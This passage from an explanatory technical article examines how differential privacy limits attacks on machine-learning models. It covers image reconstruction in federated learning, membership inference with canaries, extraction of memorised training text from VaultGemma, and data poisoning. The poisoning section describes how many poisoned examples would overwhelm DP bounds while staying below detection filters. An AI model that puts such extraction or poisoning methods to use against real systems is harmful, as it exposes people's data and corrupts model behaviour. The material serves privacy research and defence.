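- *Model Inversion Attack against Federated Unlearning* (2025) describes an attack that tries to recover images whose influence a federated model is supposed to have forgotten. The reconstructions lost most of their important features once the noise in each coordinate exceeded a standard deviation of 0.003. Accuracy was 80.6 percent with noise of 0.001, 76.4 percent with 0.003 and 65.3 percent with 0.009.
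- *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) tests image models fine-tuned with LoRA. Noise of 0.1 removed much of the recoverable information, while noise of 0.01 was too weak to stop the attack.

The two thresholds are not comparable, because the same noise has a larger effect when gradients are small or have many coordinates. They also do not correspond to any ε unless the participants clip their gradients before adding the noise.

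Tests that report ε suggest that even weak privacy guarantees stop reconstruction. In *Defending against Reconstruction Attacks through Differentially Private Federated Learning*, a study of chest X-rays, every privacy budget up to ε = 10 prevented the attack. The researchers also ran the reconstructed images through models that estimate a patient's sex and age. The sex estimates were no better than guessing, and the age estimates were off by about 19 years on average.

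### Does very weak noise still help?

Ziller (2023), in *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging*, reports that DP with very large values of ε can make reconstruction impossible with almost no loss of performance, and concludes that training medical models without any DP is negligent.

Weak noise can also reduce membership inference, although the evidence is less reassuring. Mitchell and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 on Enron emails, using a noise multiplier of only 1/256. The formal guarantee was practically meaningless because, in the worst case, an attacker would only have to tell apart two normal distributions about 9,300 standard deviations apart, compared with about 1.7 at ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

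Mitchell and colleagues considered leakage worrying if an attack could identify 75 percent of the canaries at a false positive rate of 25 percent. After about 1,350 steps, the noise had reduced leakage below this level for every older type of canary, including random text and real emails. But it stayed above this level for some of their own canaries, which they had generated with another version of Gemma 3 at a high temperature, which makes the output less predictable. These emails were unusual enough to stand out but similar enough to normal text for the model to memorise them.

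The noisy model also needed about 2,700 steps to match the quality of ordinary fine-tuning, and some of the new canaries were still above the threshold at that point. Someone who audited the model only with older canaries would have wrongly concluded the noise was strong enough. Weak noise is better than none, but how much it helps depends on which attacks exist, whereas a small ε also limits future attacks.

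### Two tests of VaultGemma

Tests of the same privately trained model can give very different results. The *VaultGemma* team sampled about a million sequences from the training data, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and checked whether it produced the next 50. They found no memorisation, even counting completions that differed from the original by up to 10 percent. The same test found memorisation in every non-private Gemma model.

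In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026) used the same prompt length but chose texts that a model was likely to have memorised. They took 14,460 sequences from the Pile, a public collection of training text. Each sequence occurred there at least five times, and its first 50 tokens were always followed by the same text. The table shows how often each model reproduced the next 50 tokens.

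| Model | Exact | Up to 10% different |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 17.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% | 21.2% |

With five attempts per sequence, VaultGemma's exact rate rose to 9.8 percent and that of Gemma 2 2B to 13.6 percent.

The results of the two tests are consistent. VaultGemma completed about 1,100 of the chosen sequences, and its training data contain about 12.7 billion sequences. Even if each of the 1,100 occurred ten times, a random sample of a million sequences would include fewer than one of them on average.

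The privacy guarantee also treats repeated text differently. It covers single sequences, so it weakens with every copy. For a text that occurs in k sequences, the standard conversion multiplies ε by k and δ by

1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((k−1)ε)

VaultGemma's guarantee of ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ weakens to ε = 10 and δ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁷ for a text that appears five times in the training data. At 13 copies, δ exceeds 1 and the guarantee provides no protection. The team sampled some documents up to seven times, so two web pages with the same passage could produce 14 copies of it.

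Diwan and colleagues could not check whether VaultGemma had trained on their sequences, or how often, because Google has not published the data. Language models can sometimes complete a text they have never seen, so some of the 7.6 percent may not be memorisation. That explanation is unlikely for one example, in which VaultGemma was given the first half of a SHA-1 hash, a random-looking string of 40 characters, and produced the second half. The chance of guessing it is about 1 in 10²⁴. If the hash had occurred in only one training sequence, the guarantee would have kept the probability of this completion below about one in nine billion, so it almost certainly occurred in several.

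It is also uncertain how much the noise reduced memorisation. VaultGemma's memorisation rate was about 30 percent lower than that of Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same data mixture. But Gemma 2 2B has twice as many parameters, and larger models usually memorise more. Llama 3.2 1B is closer in size but was trained on different data.

Diwan and colleagues also sent 200 short prompts to VaultGemma, asking for the contact details of people with common first names. Two answers contained details of real people that the researchers could confirm online. They stress that this does not prove memorisation.

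Removing duplicates before training would make the per-sequence guarantee more useful. Protecting all of one user's text would also help, but it would not cover a phone number that many people have posted.

### Limiting the influence of poisoned data

An attacker who can add examples to the training data may try to change the model's behaviour, perhaps by making a spam filter accept a certain sender. DP also limits this, because it limits how much any one example, including a malicious one, can change the probability of any outcome.

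Suppose a model trained on clean data would accept the sender with probability p. If the attacker adds k poisoned examples and δ is negligible, that probability rises to at most e^(kε)·p. The table shows this limit for p = 0.1 percent.

| Poisoned examples | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11% | 0.27% | 0.74% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 2.0% | 40% |
| 5 | 0.16% | 15% | Over 99% |
| 10 | 0.27% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
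| 50 | 15% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The protection weakens exponentially with the number of poisoned examples and disappears at about ln(1/p)/ε examples. For p = 0.001, that is 69 examples at ε = 0.1, seven at ε = 1 and three or four at ε = 2. If the privacy unit is a user, these limits count malicious users, however many examples each one contributes.

Other defences have the opposite weakness. According to Modi and colleagues, filters that look for poisoned data in statistics of the whole data set, such as the covariance of the gradients, fail when less than about 1 percent of the data is poisoned. An attacker could therefore add 100 poisoned examples to a set of a million, which is too few for such a filter to detect but too many for DP to give a useful limit at ε = 1. The attack might still fail, since clipping limits how far each example can move the model, but neither defence guarantees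 that it will.
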